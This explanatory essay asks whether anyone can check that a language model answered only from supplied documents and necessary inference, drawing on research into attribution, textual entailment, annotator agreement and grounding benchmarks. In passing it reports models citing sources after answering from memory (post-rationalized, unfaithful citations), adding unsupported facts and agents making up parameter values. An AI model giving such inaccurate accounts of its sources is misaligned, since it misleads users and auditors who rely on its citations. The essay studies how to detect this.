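# Can anyone check that a language model used only external knowledge or necessary inference?

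## What the instruction asks and why compliance is hard to see

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting how a given text continues. It learns to do this by training on an enormous body of writing, and it picks up many facts in the process. Users do not always want those facts in its answers. Suppose a British company sets up an assistant for its staff. When an employee asks how many days of paid leave she gets, the software finds the right page of the company's policy manual and the model writes a reply. The company wants the reply to rest on its own manual, not on employment-law websites or other firms' handbooks, so it gives the model a standing instruction to answer only from the manual and what necessarily follows from it.

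The instruction has no known author, and developers word it in many ways. OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide*, written for a model released in April 2025, includes a version that begins "Only use the documents in the provided External Context" and gives the model a fixed refusal to use when the documents don't answer the question. A looser version in the guide lets the model add some of its own knowledge if the question calls for basic facts and it is confident of them. In *EvidenT* (2026), a design for company assistants, the model must tell the user when the documentation does not explicitly answer the question, then list any related details with citations.

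Oracle's help page *How can I best reduce the risk of my agent showing hallucinations?* is stricter and advises telling the model not to add or infer anything beyond the supplied information. Read literally, that would stop the assistant from telling an employee who works half the usual hours that she gets half the leave, even if the manual makes leave proportional to hours. An instruction that permits necessary inference allows this answer, because it must be true if the manual is right. But many everyday inferences also need a bridging premise, an unstated fact that the reader adds to the text, and it is less clear whether the instruction permits those.

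### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model's output depends on its weights and its prompt. The weights are numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed once the model is in use. Researchers call the information in them parametric knowledge. The prompt is all the text the model receives when someone asks a question: the developer's instructions, the question and any documents.

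The documents usually reach the model through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Aalto University's course page *Reference texts and retrieval augmented generation* describes the steps. Software searches a collection for relevant passages by keyword, by comparing embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text), or both, and adds those passages to the prompt. The model then generates a reply from the question and the passages, typically under an instruction to use only the context provided.

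The reply comes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, describe the process with a formula that comes, in shortened form, to this:

rᵢ ~ p( · | C, Q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

C is the supplied text, or context, Q is the question, and r₁ to rᵢ₋₁ are the tokens of the reply so far. From these the model computes p, a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws the next token, rᵢ, according to those probabilities. The new token joins the text and the computation runs again. The manual is part of the input. The weights have no term of their own in the formula because they turn the input into probabilities, so they are involved in producing every token, including those the model copies straight from the manual. The output is "28", with nothing to show whether the number came from page 14 or from training.

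No model can obey the instruction literally, because a model without parametric knowledge could not read English. The instruction has to mean that the *facts* in the answer must come from the supplied text, while the model's command of the language can come from anywhere.

The system's logs show which pages the software fetched and placed in the prompt, but not whether the model used them. Augenstein (2026), in the conference lecture *Understanding LLMs’ Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, warned against confusing access to context with use of it. An auditor outside the company that runs the model may have even less evidence. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* lists token probabilities among the options that developers must drop from their requests when they move to these models. Without them, an auditor would have to estimate how much a page of the manual raised the chance of "28"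 by asking the question many times.

### Two opposite meanings of "external knowledge"

In research on retrieval, "external" knowledge is knowledge outside the model's weights that someone gives the model along with the question. *Reliability Across Parametric and External Knowledge* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses the word this way, as does OpenAI in its term "External Context". Augenstein calls it contextual knowledge.

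Elsewhere, "external" means external to the *document*. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations*, a documentation page for the Claude models, has a tip headed "External knowledge restriction", which recommends telling Claude to use the provided documents and not its general knowledge. Retrieval researchers call that general knowledge parametric. Guidelines for annotators, the people who judge whether a passage supports a sentence, often follow the same usage as Anthropic's page and tell them to disregard external knowledge, meaning anything they know that the passage does not contain. "Use only external knowledge" and "use no external knowledge" can therefore be the same instruction, written by people who use the term differently. Below, "external knowledge" always means information given to the model at the time of the question, as it does in retrieval research.

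### Truth, support and use

Someone checking the assistant's reply might want to know whether it is true, whether the manual supports it, or whether the model used the manual to produce it. People confuse these questions because the answer to all three is yes when the assistant works as it should. But the answers can easily differ. Suppose the manual grants 28 days of leave, which is also the legal minimum for full-time workers in Britain.

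| Reply | How it came about | True? | Supported by the manual? | Manual used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 days | The model read the manual | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 28 days | The model recalled the legal minimum | Yes | Yes | No |
| 28 days | The model read the manual, but the company has since raised the figure to 30 | No | Yes | Yes |
| The law lets employers count bank holidays towards the 28 days | The model recalled it; the manual does not mention it | Yes | No | No |
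| 33 days | The model misread a rule about carrying over five unused days | No | No | Yes |

The instruction concerns support and use. Truth is a separate matter, and a model that faithfully repeats an outdated manual has obeyed.

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) names two ways to link a model's statement to a source. A corroborative attribution identifies a source that supports the statement. The paper lists three common tests for this: the source contains the statement word for word, the statement is a valid paraphrase of something in the source, or the statement follows logically from the source. A contributive attribution identifies a source that helped produce the statement. The test for this is counterfactual, such as how much the model's output would differ if one document had been left out of its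 training data.

The running example is the Moon's diameter, which the model gives as 3,475 kilometers. Under the version of the test that compares meaning, a document contributed to this answer if the model trained without it would have answered "At least 3,000 kilometers", but not if that model would have answered 3,475,000 meters, which is the same length.

Worledge and colleagues note that the sources corroborating an answer do not depend on the model. If a different model gave the same answer, the same sources would support it. Support is a relation between two texts, so an auditor can check it using only those texts. An unsupported answer breaks the instruction however the model produced it, but a supported answer may or may not comply, because the check cannot show how the model arrived at it.

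That paper defines contribution only for training documents. Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied the idea to text in the prompt, where the comparison takes far less computation because it requires no retraining. It measures how much the probability of the original reply falls when a sentence is deleted from the context. They point out that a contributive method can identify a sentence that the model misread, as with the 33 days in the table, while a corroborative method might find nothing, because no sentence supports the mistake.

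Even researchers who set out to test strictly whether a model used a text can end up testing whether the text supports its reply. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Truly Ground?*, Lee, Joo and colleagues (2023) imagine a personnel department that asks a model about job candidates and supplies their résumés. One sample reply includes a claim from the model's parametric knowledge, which makes the candidate look better qualified than the résumé warrants. The researchers therefore require a grounded reply to use all the necessary facts in the supplied text and no knowledge from anywhere else, including the model's parameters. However, their score breaks the reply into single facts and checks whether each one is present in the supplied text, so a fact the model recalled passes if it is also in the résumé. To distinguish recalled facts from those taken from the text, they built a second version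 of their dataset with altered facts.

### Identical output, different routes

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example. A user asks, "What is the capital of Germany?" One of the retrieved documents contains the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin", and the model answers Berlin and cites that document. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have produced the answer from its weights and then found a document that agreed. Because the answer and citation are the same in both cases, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues conjecture that judging a citation requires knowledge of the process as well as the output.

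They call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. They use the term "post-rationalization" for answering first and attaching a citation afterwards. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, put unfaithful citations at roughly one in seven on questions based on Wikipedia.

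The answer "Berlin" is overdetermined, because the model would have given it from either the supplied text or its parametric knowledge alone. The same is true of the 28 days of leave, at least for a model that has learned British employment law. The opening hours of the company canteen are probably not overdetermined, since training text is unlikely to contain them. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) gives AI agents questions about company records, tells them to answer only from data they have read, and says in the same prompt that the companies are not public. Prior knowledge should help little with such questions, so a correct answer is better evidence that the agent used the data.

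Whether an answer is overdetermined depends on the model as well as the question. The test is a closed-book control, in which the question is asked again without the documents, and it must be repeated because a model can guess right. Kim and colleagues asked each question ten times with no supporting text. They counted the answer as known to the model if at least seven replies were correct and as unknown if none were, and they excluded questions with one to six correct replies. They then paired the questions with documents, some of which held an answer and some of which were no help. Where the model already knew the answer and the document also held one, they studied only documents that contradicted the model, because an agreeing document gives the model nothing to correct. That exclusion is reasonable if the aim is to improve answers, but it removes the hardest cases for an auditor, in which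 reading and recall yield indistinguishable output, as Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Attribution Blind Spot*.

Overdetermination also makes it hard to define "use". By Augenstein's definition, a model uses its context if the context changes its output distribution, the set of probabilities p in the formula above. But if the model would have given "Berlin" a probability of nearly one with no documents, adding the document can hardly change that distribution, however closely the model's computation drew on the document. This is an old puzzle about causes. If two stones hit a window at the same moment, removing either one still leaves the window broken.

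Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, give the example of a passage of software documentation that correctly states that a certain command works in version 1 of pandas, a data analysis library. The passage supports the model's answer, but if the model already learned the fact in training, removing the passage has little effect, and an attribution method may give the passage a score near zero. A low score can therefore mean either that a passage is irrelevant or that the model didn't need it. In the paper's tests of four attribution methods, the scores were unreliable whenever the same knowledge was in both the context and the weights.

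Even when the reply is the same either way, the route matters because the two routes may lead to different answers on the next question or after the next edition of the manual. An assistant that recalls the legal minimum will still answer 28 after the company raises its figure to 30, and no check made while the two figures agreed would have revealed the problem.

The stakes are higher in law and medicine. Worledge and colleagues describe a lawyer who has a model draft a rental contract and needs to know that it has not borrowed terms from another state's contracts. Wallat and colleagues name legal and medical questions as areas where the documents are so complex that checking the answer against them is difficult, and where misplaced trust does harm. Researchers who test forecasting may give a model only documents from before an election and ask who will win, but if its training data runs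 past election day, the model can recall the winner and the test no longer measures forecasting. A company that audits its own assistant, as with the résumés, may have to show that nothing from outside the file affected a decision about a person.

The evidence available to any of them is indirect. They can compare the answer with the supplied text, remove or alter that text, or plant words in it to see whether citations follow them. They can test how well models follow instructions to ignore knowledge from training, and set tasks that separate inference from recall. They can also examine the model's internal states, ask the model for its source, or search and restrict the training data.

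## When a conclusion counts as a necessary inference

Suppose an auditor could follow every step of a language model's computation. A company document contains the sentence "The head office is in Lyon". An employee asks which country the head office is in, and the model answers "France". The auditor sees the model take "Lyon" from the document, retrieve from its weights that Lyon is in France, and combine the two. She still can't tell whether the model obeyed an instruction to use only the document and what necessarily follows from it. That depends on what "necessarily follows" means, and researchers' definitions give different verdicts on this case.

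### Strict entailment

In logic, premises entail a conclusion if no possible situation makes all the premises true and the conclusion false. Suppose the company's documents also contain these two sentences:

- All branches in region R close on Monday.
- Branch 12 is in region R.

It follows from the documents alone that branch 12 closes on Monday. A reader can see this without knowing anything about the company, because the deduction depends only on its form. M(b) follows from ∀x (R(x) → M(x)) and R(b), whatever R, M and b stand for.

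They do not supply every premise for "France". A situation in which the head office is in Lyon and Lyon belongs to Switzerland is contrary to fact, but it contains no contradiction, so the sentence about Lyon does not strictly entail the answer. The full deduction looks like this:

1. The head office is in Lyon. (from the document)
2. Lyon is in France. (bridging premise)
3. Anything in a city is also in the country that contains the city. (bridging premise)
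4. Therefore the head office is in France.

Hardly anyone would notice the premise about cities and countries. The premise about Lyon is a fact the model recalls from training, and it may be about the wrong place. Mississippi also has a town called Lyon, and the company's head office could be there.

Some inferences in ordinary language depend on the meanings of words as well as on form. Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch (2005), in *Local Textual Inference*, give the example "Tony Hall arrived in Baghdad on Sunday night", from which a reader can conclude that Hall was in Baghdad that night. An auditor should clearly allow this inference, but the line between knowing a language and knowing the world is blurred. Zaenen and colleagues are unsure whether knowing that Tuesday follows Monday is knowledge of the language or of the world. Even the deduction about branch 12 has this problem if the employee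 asks whether the branch is open on 7 December 2026, because the answer then needs the premise that this date is a Monday.

Writers also suggest things they do not guarantee. Someone who writes "I had the time to read your paper" implies that she read it, but she could add without contradiction that she played tennis instead. Zaenen and colleagues would count such implications as inferences when a reader has only one sentence to go on and nothing in it cancels them, but they are not necessary inferences. If a staff manual contains the sentence "Some employees may work from home", a model that tells an employee "not everyone may work from home" has gone beyond what that sentence guarantees.

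The strict definition also has awkward results. The statement that 17 is a prime number is true in every possible situation, so every document entails it, including a policy on paid leave. Worse, if one page gives all employees exactly 28 days of leave and another gives them exactly 30, no possible situation makes both pages true, so together they entail every statement.

### What a typical reader would conclude

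Most research on language processing uses a looser relation called textual entailment. PASCAL, a European research network, ran a competition in which programs had to judge whether one short text followed from another. In the opening paper of the *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), Dagan, Glickman and Magnini define the relation by what people would typically infer, given a common understanding of language and common background knowledge. *7th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2011* (2011), the guidelines for a later competition run by the US standards institute NIST, gives the wording that became standard, which is that a text T entails a hypothesis H when a person who reads T would typically conclude that H is "most likely true".

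"Most likely" is much weaker than "must". One text in the 2005 data mentions a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis is that the cardinal died in 1993. Dagan, Glickman and Magnini concede that he could have been wounded in the shootout and died the following year. They still count the pair as entailment because their guidelines accept very probable inferences.

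The definition also allows the reader to use background knowledge, but NIST requires that "text and knowledge entail H, but knowledge alone cannot". "France" passes this test because a reader who knows where Lyon is still needs the text to learn where the company is. The guidelines also exclude knowledge from other documents in the collection, unless it helps to interpret the sentence. A report that a trial "is expected to start on December 16" does not entail that the defendant went to court that day, even if another article confirms that he did.

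NIST wrote the rule with human readers in mind, and it is hard to apply to a model trained on a large part of the web. If the company is well known, the model may have learned both that Lyon is in France and that the company is French. It can then answer "France" either by combining the document with Lyon's location, which the rule allows, or by relying on the company's nationality, which the rule forbids because that fact answers the question without the document.

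A reader's background knowledge can also be false. One worked example in NIST's guidelines is a report about visitors at the receding edge of Exit Glacier in Kenai Fjords National Park, Alaska. NIST concludes from it that ice is melting in the Arctic, using the bridging premise "Alaska is in the Arctic". Although the inference seems natural, the report does not support it. The premise is true of northern Alaska, but Kenai Fjords is on the south coast, roughly 700 kilometers south of the Arctic Circle.

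### "According to the document"

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2023) defines attribution for the output of language models. A statement s, read at time t, is attributable to the passages P that a system offers as its source if and only if a generic hearer would, "with a chosen level of confidence", affirm the sentence "According to P, s", with s interpreted relative to t.

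Before applying the test, the checker must work out what the reply means in its conversation. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out and gets the reply "he was 25 years old". The checker expands this to "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released" and then looks at the source, which gives Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968. The source does not mention his age, but Rashkin and colleagues judge it reasonable to say that according to the source he was 25.

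The phrase "according to" lets a writer say that a source supports a claim without saying that the claim is true. As Zaenen and colleagues point out, a journalist who writes "According to the press, Ames was a successful spy" does not commit herself to the claim that he was one.

The definition leaves the required level of confidence open, so it does not settle the Lyon example. Most people would probably accept "According to the document, the head office is in France", but a lawyer who needs to know which country's courts have authority over the company might want the document to name the country. Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge that real raters differ in how much they know and how strictly they apply the test. In another of their examples, a source gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the reply is that the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy lasts 558 minutes.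 The addition is certain, but the reader has to know that those films make up the trilogy and assume that the reply refers to the theatrical versions.

A model can also pass this test without using the source. Rashkin and colleagues tested a model that was given only the conversation, without the document, and about 15% of its replies were still both intelligible and attributable to the document.

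### The dilemma over bridging premises

An auditor who wants a firm rule could forbid every bridging premise. How much this would rule out depends on what counts as one. Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *WICE*, built a dataset from sentences in Wikipedia and the web pages those sentences cite, and had a language model split each sentence into smaller claims. In a sample of 50 sentences that their sources supported at least in part, 3.1% of the smaller claims needed background knowledge and another 52.8% needed some inference about the situation described. The ban would rule out few claims if only explicit facts about the world count as bridging premises, but it could rule out more than half if tacit assumptions about how situations normally work count too. The sample is harder than ordinary text because the researchers had already removed sentences that a simple program classified as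 fully supported.

The ban would most restrict the answers that people most want from an assistant. An employee can find the sentence about Lyon on her own. She asks the assistant to connect the document to her situation, which often requires a fact that the document's author thought too obvious to write down.

The alternative is to allow common knowledge. Zaenen and colleagues think it pointless to exclude commonly available, static facts, such as that Baghdad is in Iraq, but they want a more explicit definition of what is allowed. They found the 2005 competition data inconsistent on this point. The annotators accepted that BSE, the cattle disease, is short for "bovine spongiform encephalopathy". They did not accept that the "Teen Spirit" in a text about the band Nirvana is the song "Smells Like Teen Spirit", though more people may well know about the song.

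The word "common" sets even less of a limit for a language model. The location of Lyon, the legal minimum for paid leave in Britain and the terms of a standard rental contract are all common knowledge to some people, and a model may have learned all of them in training. If the rule allows whatever a well-informed reader would know, it allows much of what the company wanted to keep out. Widely known facts can also change. A 2011 study of background knowledge used "Berlusconi is prime minister of Italy" as an example of a well-known fact, but he left office that November.

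### Listing, stating or grading the background

That study, LoBue and Yates's *Types of Common-Sense Knowledge Needed for Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2011), provides some evidence on whether anyone could list the permitted background. They took 600 pairs of texts from one of the entailment competitions and kept the 108 that needed more than knowledge of language. One of the two researchers spent over three months writing out the reasoning for all 108, step by step. For a text about a woman who had octuplets and six other children, the added premises were that octuplets are eight children and that 8 + 6 = 14.

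The 108 pairs needed 221 statements of background knowledge, and 20 categories covered 97% of them. Geography was the largest category, at 16.5%. Five students sorted the statements into the categories and agreed almost perfectly on arithmetic and geography. They agreed much less on categories such as "prominent relationship", which includes the assumption that a painter linked to a painting probably painted it.

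A company could therefore allow arithmetic, calendars and geography and expect people to apply the rule consistently. Under that rule, "France" is a permitted answer. A complete list of categories seems unachievable. The 97% figure comes from the same statements that LoBue and Yates used to derive their categories, so it is weak evidence that the categories would cover new texts. Some of the remaining statements fitted no category, such as the premise that motorcycle manufacturers often sponsor racing teams. Other categories are too dangerous to permit without restriction. One, which they call "omniscience", assumes that a text mentions everything relevant, so anything it omits is false. A model that made this assumption about a staff manual would tell an employee that the company offers no sabbaticals because the manual never mentions them.

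Another approach is to let the model use any bridging premise, as long as the reply states that premise. The reply would be "The head office is in Lyon. The document does not name the country, but Lyon is in France." The employee can see which part came from outside the document and can object if she knows the office is in Lyon, Mississippi. The auditor can apply the strict definition to the document and the stated premises together, and no longer has to guess what a typical reader would assume.

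But stating a premise does not make it acceptable. Suppose the model adds "If the head office is in Lyon, the company has 400 employees" and concludes that the company has 400 employees. The deduction is strictly valid, and it passes NIST's test because the added premise does not entail the conclusion without the document. Only the added premise is doubtful, so someone has to check each such premise against another source. Stating every premise, even the one about cities and countries, would also make a model's replies unreadable. And the stated premises may not be the ones that produced the answer. LoBue and Yates warn that their written reasoning may not be the only route from a text to its conclusion, and it takes controlled experiments to tell whether a model combined its premises or simply recalled "France".

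The remaining option is to grade inferences instead of sorting them into "follows" and "does not follow". Weir, Sanders and colleagues did this in *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic* for entailment trees, in which a program supports a conclusion with a few premises, supports each of those with further premises, and so on. They argue that the field had never had a clear procedure for deciding whether a step in such a tree is valid. Their annotators scored premises from 1 to 5 for relevance and redundancy, and on science questions also for whether they were true. They then scored the whole step for sufficiency, using more than 30 specific checks.

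GPT-4 and ChatGPT generated roughly 1,000 reasoning steps, one of which was meant to support the conclusion that erosion best explains the width of the Grand Canyon. Its premises are that the canyon's landscape has changed by becoming wider, that erosion is one process that can change a landscape, and that the canyon is a landscape. All three are true, but none establishes that erosion widened the canyon, and the step scored 2. Only 27% of the steps scored 4 or 5.

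Weir and colleagues still needed a yes-or-no label to test programs, so they counted a score of 4 or more as valid. A step can score 4 even if it lacks minor information that makes no difference to an ordinary person's reasoning. The missing premise that Lyon is in France fits that description well. Grading makes judgments more orderly, but whoever sets the threshold still decides how much unstated background to allow.

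For an audit, the most useful of these options is to have the model state its premises, except for a short list of kinds of premise it may leave unstated, such as arithmetic and the calendar. This doesn't define necessary inference for all purposes, but it means that people disagree about particular sentences that someone can look up, rather than about the vague question of what follows.

### How far people agree about what follows

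The figures below come from people who judged inferences under written guidelines. Raw agreement is the share of judgments that match. The statistics κ (kappa) and α (alpha) correct for matches that would happen by chance, so that 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. For two judges,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. In the 2005 competition about half of the pairs were true, so pₑ was about 0.5, and an observed agreement of 0.8 gives a κ of 0.6.

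| Source | What people judged | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL | Whether a text entails a hypothesis | about 80% | κ = 0.6 |
| Rashkin and colleagues | Whether a source supports a model's output | 88–92% | α = 0.69–0.79 |
| Kamoi and colleagues | Whether a web page supports a claim fully, partly or not at all | not given | α = 0.62 |
| Weir and colleagues | Whether premises suffice for a conclusion | 79% | α = 0.53 |
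| Two earlier datasets, as measured by Weir and colleagues | Whether a reasoning step is valid | 70% and 61% | α = 0.34 and 0.31 |

The tasks differ too much to rank, but the studies of entailment trees can be compared with each other. Under the instructions for the earlier datasets, annotators judged little more than whether the reasoning "goes wrong". Detailed criteria raised agreement considerably, although some of the gain may be because the annotators were four of the paper's own authors. Weir and colleagues attribute most of the remaining disagreements to human error, such as overlooking one of the checks.

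Published datasets look more certain than the judgments behind them because their makers remove the hard cases. The organizers of the 2005 competition discarded the 20% of pairs on which their judges disagreed, then another 13% that seemed controversial. Other teams that judged samples of the remaining pairs agreed with the official answers 91% to 96% of the time. In the first version of their paper, Kamoi and colleagues report dropping 12.5% of the sentences in one part of their data because the workers' votes were too divided, and call these cases "quite subjective". An auditor cannot drop such cases because users will ask about them.

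People who agree on a verdict may still have different reasons. When the workers in that study agreed that a page supported a claim, they picked exactly the same sentences as evidence only 56.1% of the time. Some of these differences are harmless, because a page can contain the same fact twice.

Expertise also affects the verdicts. In the attribution study, two of the researchers judged 50 examples from each of two tasks as experts, and the trained raters agreed with each other more than with these experts (α against the experts was 0.54 and 0.61). Where the evidence was vague, the raters tended to be lenient and the experts strict. For example, the raters accepted a reply that named John Mayer as the founder of a charity, and the experts did not. The source's sentence about the founding gave only the surname, although the next sentence mentioned "john mayer items". The raters may have taken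 the full name from the next sentence, or they may have supplied the bridging premise without noticing, because they already knew who Mayer was.

Larger groups of annotators make it easier to tell carelessness from real differences in reading. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) gives an example that 100 people judged. The premise is "Technological advances generally come in waves that crest and eventually subside", and the hypothesis is "Advances in electronics come in waves". Of the 100, 82 chose entailment, 17 chose neutral and one chose contradiction. The paper attributes the split to different views of how "electronics" relates to "technological advances". The word "generally" matters too, because it allows exceptions and electronics could be one. The 17 are therefore right under the strict definition, while the 82 are right under the definition based on a typical reader.

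*Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) compares two datasets in which annotators explained their labels. Raw agreement was lowest for explanations that appealed to factual knowledge, at 67% and 70%, compared with 80% or more for those that appealed to inferential knowledge. Few explanations appealed to factual knowledge, so this is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the difficulty with bridging premises.

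The user's question can also change the verdict. Canby, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Query-Conditioned Natural Language Inference*, use the sentences "Jack is working in the park" and "Jack is sleeping in the park". The two sentences contradict each other as a whole but agree as answers to "Where is Jack?" An auditor therefore has to decide whether the document must support the model's entire reply or only the part that answers the question.

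*In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) reviews research that treats such disagreement as information about ambiguity and about the annotators, and that keeps the spread of labels instead of reducing it to one. An auditor could do the same and report that 82 of 100 readers accepted an inference. An automatic entailment checker trained on majority votes would label the electronics pair only as "entailment", which would hide the fact that 18 readers did not accept the inference.

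## Comparing the answer with the supplied text

The most common audit is to break an answer into separate claims and look for each one in the supplied text. Software can check thousands of answers this way without access to the internals of the model that wrote them. *Beyond Factual Accuracy* (2026) describes a typical version, which uses a single prompt to have a language model list the factual claims in an answer, mark each one "Yes" or "No" according to whether the sources directly support it, and copy out the supporting sentence for every "Yes". The score is the share of claims marked "Yes".

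### A worked example

Suppose the staff manual has three rules about leave:

1. Full-time employees get 28 days of paid leave a year.
2. Part-time employees get leave in proportion to their hours.
3. Employees must send leave requests to their line manager at least two weeks in advance.

An employee who works half the usual hours asks how much leave she gets and how to book it. The model replies: "You get 14 days of paid leave a year. Send your request to your line manager at least two weeks in advance. The law lets your employer count bank holidays towards your leave."

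| Claim | Matching passage | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| She gets 14 days of paid leave a year | Rules 1 and 2, with her hours from the question | Supported, by inference |
| Requests go to the line manager | Rule 3 | Supported |
| Requests must arrive two weeks in advance | Rule 3 | Supported |
| The law lets employers count bank holidays | None | Not supported |

The supported share is 3/4, or 75%, but it can change with how the software divides the same reply into claims. If the software keeps the sentence about requests as a single claim, the share falls to 2/3. If it instead extracts "the employee has a line manager" as a fifth claim, the share rises to 4/5.

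Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, note that splitting a text into claims has no natural end. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains a claim about each state, but someone could also extract "California exists". They therefore judge a splitting method by whether the original text entails the claims, whether the claims cover everything checkable in it, and whether each claim keeps enough context, rather than by how small the claims are.

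Lost context can make a false match look like support. The Claimify paper gives the example of a sentence that calls Miller, an adviser to President Trump, the architect of the president's immigration policies. If software shortens this to "Miller has been described as an architect", a page about a building architect called John Miller supports it. The paper's own program, Claimify, puts the context it infers in square brackets so that readers can see it. It extracts nothing from sentences whose ambiguity it cannot resolve, which were up to 5.4% of sentences in the paper's tests. An auditor would have to read those sentences herself, since any of them could contain outside knowledge.

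The share is also unstable for short replies. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (2026) reports supported shares between 78.8% and 86.4% on four sets of questions and 66.9% on a fifth, where answers typically held only two or three claims. It attributes the low figure to small mismatches in units or in the date of the data. Someone who wants to know whether the model obeyed needs a yes or no rather than a percentage, because the sentence about bank holidays breaks the instruction however many other claims the reply contains.

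### Who decides what counts as support

Some auditors use an entailment model, a program trained on pairs of texts that people have labelled. Given a passage and a claim, it usually labels the claim as entailed, contradicted or neutral, according to *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025). Neutral means the passage neither establishes the claim nor rules it out. Both neutral and contradicted claims fail this audit.

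Others use a general language model as a judge and write down the standard it should apply. The verdict depends heavily on how that standard is worded. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) includes a judge prompt that does not count correct details missing from the reference answer as hallucinations. That suits someone who wants to catch false statements, but it would pass the sentence about bank holidays, which is true. *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) has a prompt much closer to what the company needs. It allows paraphrase and direct inference, provided the inference is "strictly logical based ONLY on the provided text". The judge then has the same instruction as the model it checks, and may be no better at following it.

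### Counting words and counting facts

Adlakha, BehnamGhader and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering*, wanted a measure that was cheaper than paying for GPT-4 to judge every reply. Their K-Precision counts words, or more exactly tokens:

K-Precision = (tokens in the reply that also occur in the passage) / (all tokens in the reply)

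The word-overlap score is easy to compute but can be misleading. Compared with rule 1, the false reply "Full-time employees get 30 days of paid leave a year" scores 9/10, because only the number is new. The correct reply "Your annual holiday allowance is 28 days" scores only 2/7. Adlakha and colleagues acknowledge that a model could also get a perfect score by copying out the passage.

Even so, K-Precision did about as well as GPT-4, the best judge of its time. On 544 replies, its rank correlation with human labels was 0.50, compared with 0.55 for GPT-4 and 0.24 for GPT-3.5. K-Precision gave GPT-3.5's own answers to questions from Google users a score of 65.5%, and gave 94.0% to those of Flan-T5, an older model that tends to answer briefly. These scores probably exaggerate how often models went beyond the passage, because K-Precision penalizes any rewording. The human annotators found 85.3%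 of the replies in their sample fully supported.

Later work confirms that shared words are weak evidence. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) examined the values that AI agents enter as parameters and found that 51% to 57% of the made-up values also appeared somewhere in the conversation. The agents often combined unrelated fragments of the conversation.

The strict definition of grounding that Lee, Joo and colleagues proposed, under which a reply must use every necessary fact in the context and add nothing from elsewhere, leads to a measure based on facts:

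- precision = facts in the reply that the context contains / all facts in the reply
- recall = necessary facts from the context that the reply contains / all necessary facts
- grounding score (F1) = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example about leave, precision is 3/4 if the checker accepts the figure of 14 days. The manual contains four necessary facts (28 days, in proportion to hours, to the line manager, two weeks in advance), and the reply repeats only the last two, so recall is 2/4 and the score is 0.6. The reply loses marks for doing the arithmetic without repeating the rules behind it. The measure therefore works better for questions whose answers are stated in the text than for questions that require inference.

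The researchers tested how well five programs could judge whether a text contains a fact by comparing their judgments with those of people. A small model built for ranking search results matched people best, with a correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.79 for GPT-4 and 0.89 between people.

They then tested 25 language models. On unaltered Wikipedia passages with nothing irrelevant added, a version of GPT-3.5 had the best score in their main results, 65.7 out of 100. Adding passages that were related to the question but did not answer it lowered scores by an average of 10.7 points. Two Llama 2 models show why it isn't enough to look for the right answer in the reply. The basic version gave the right answer 81.6% of the time and the chat version 84.8%, but the basic version's grounding score was 26.1, compared with 55.9 for the chat version, because it went on at length and added facts from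 its weights. Across the models, though, precision was higher than recall, so much of what lowered the scores was omission, which does not break an instruction to use only the supplied text.

### Grounding benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding tests almost exactly the instruction at issue here. Each prompt contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request about it, and an instruction such as "Do not rely on external knowledge or sources." According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), the first version had 1,719 prompts and used three judge models, and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest early score, 83.6%.

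Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, kept the prompts and replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. A reply passes only if every claim that needs support has it, and a separate check fails replies that are too vague to answer the request. The final score averages the two judges. In December 2025 the results included these:

| Model | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 |
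| GPT-5 | 69.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 |
| o3 | 36.2 |

It would be easy to conclude that the best models break the instruction a quarter of the time, but the judges make too many mistakes for that. Cheng and colleagues compared candidate judges with human ratings of 320 replies. Their published precision and recall figures imply that people had rated 252 replies grounded and 68 ungrounded, and that the judges did as follows:

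| Judge | Used in | Ungrounded replies caught (of 68) | Grounded replies wrongly failed (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | First version | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | First version | 20 | 29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | First version | 19 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Second version | 33 | 42 |
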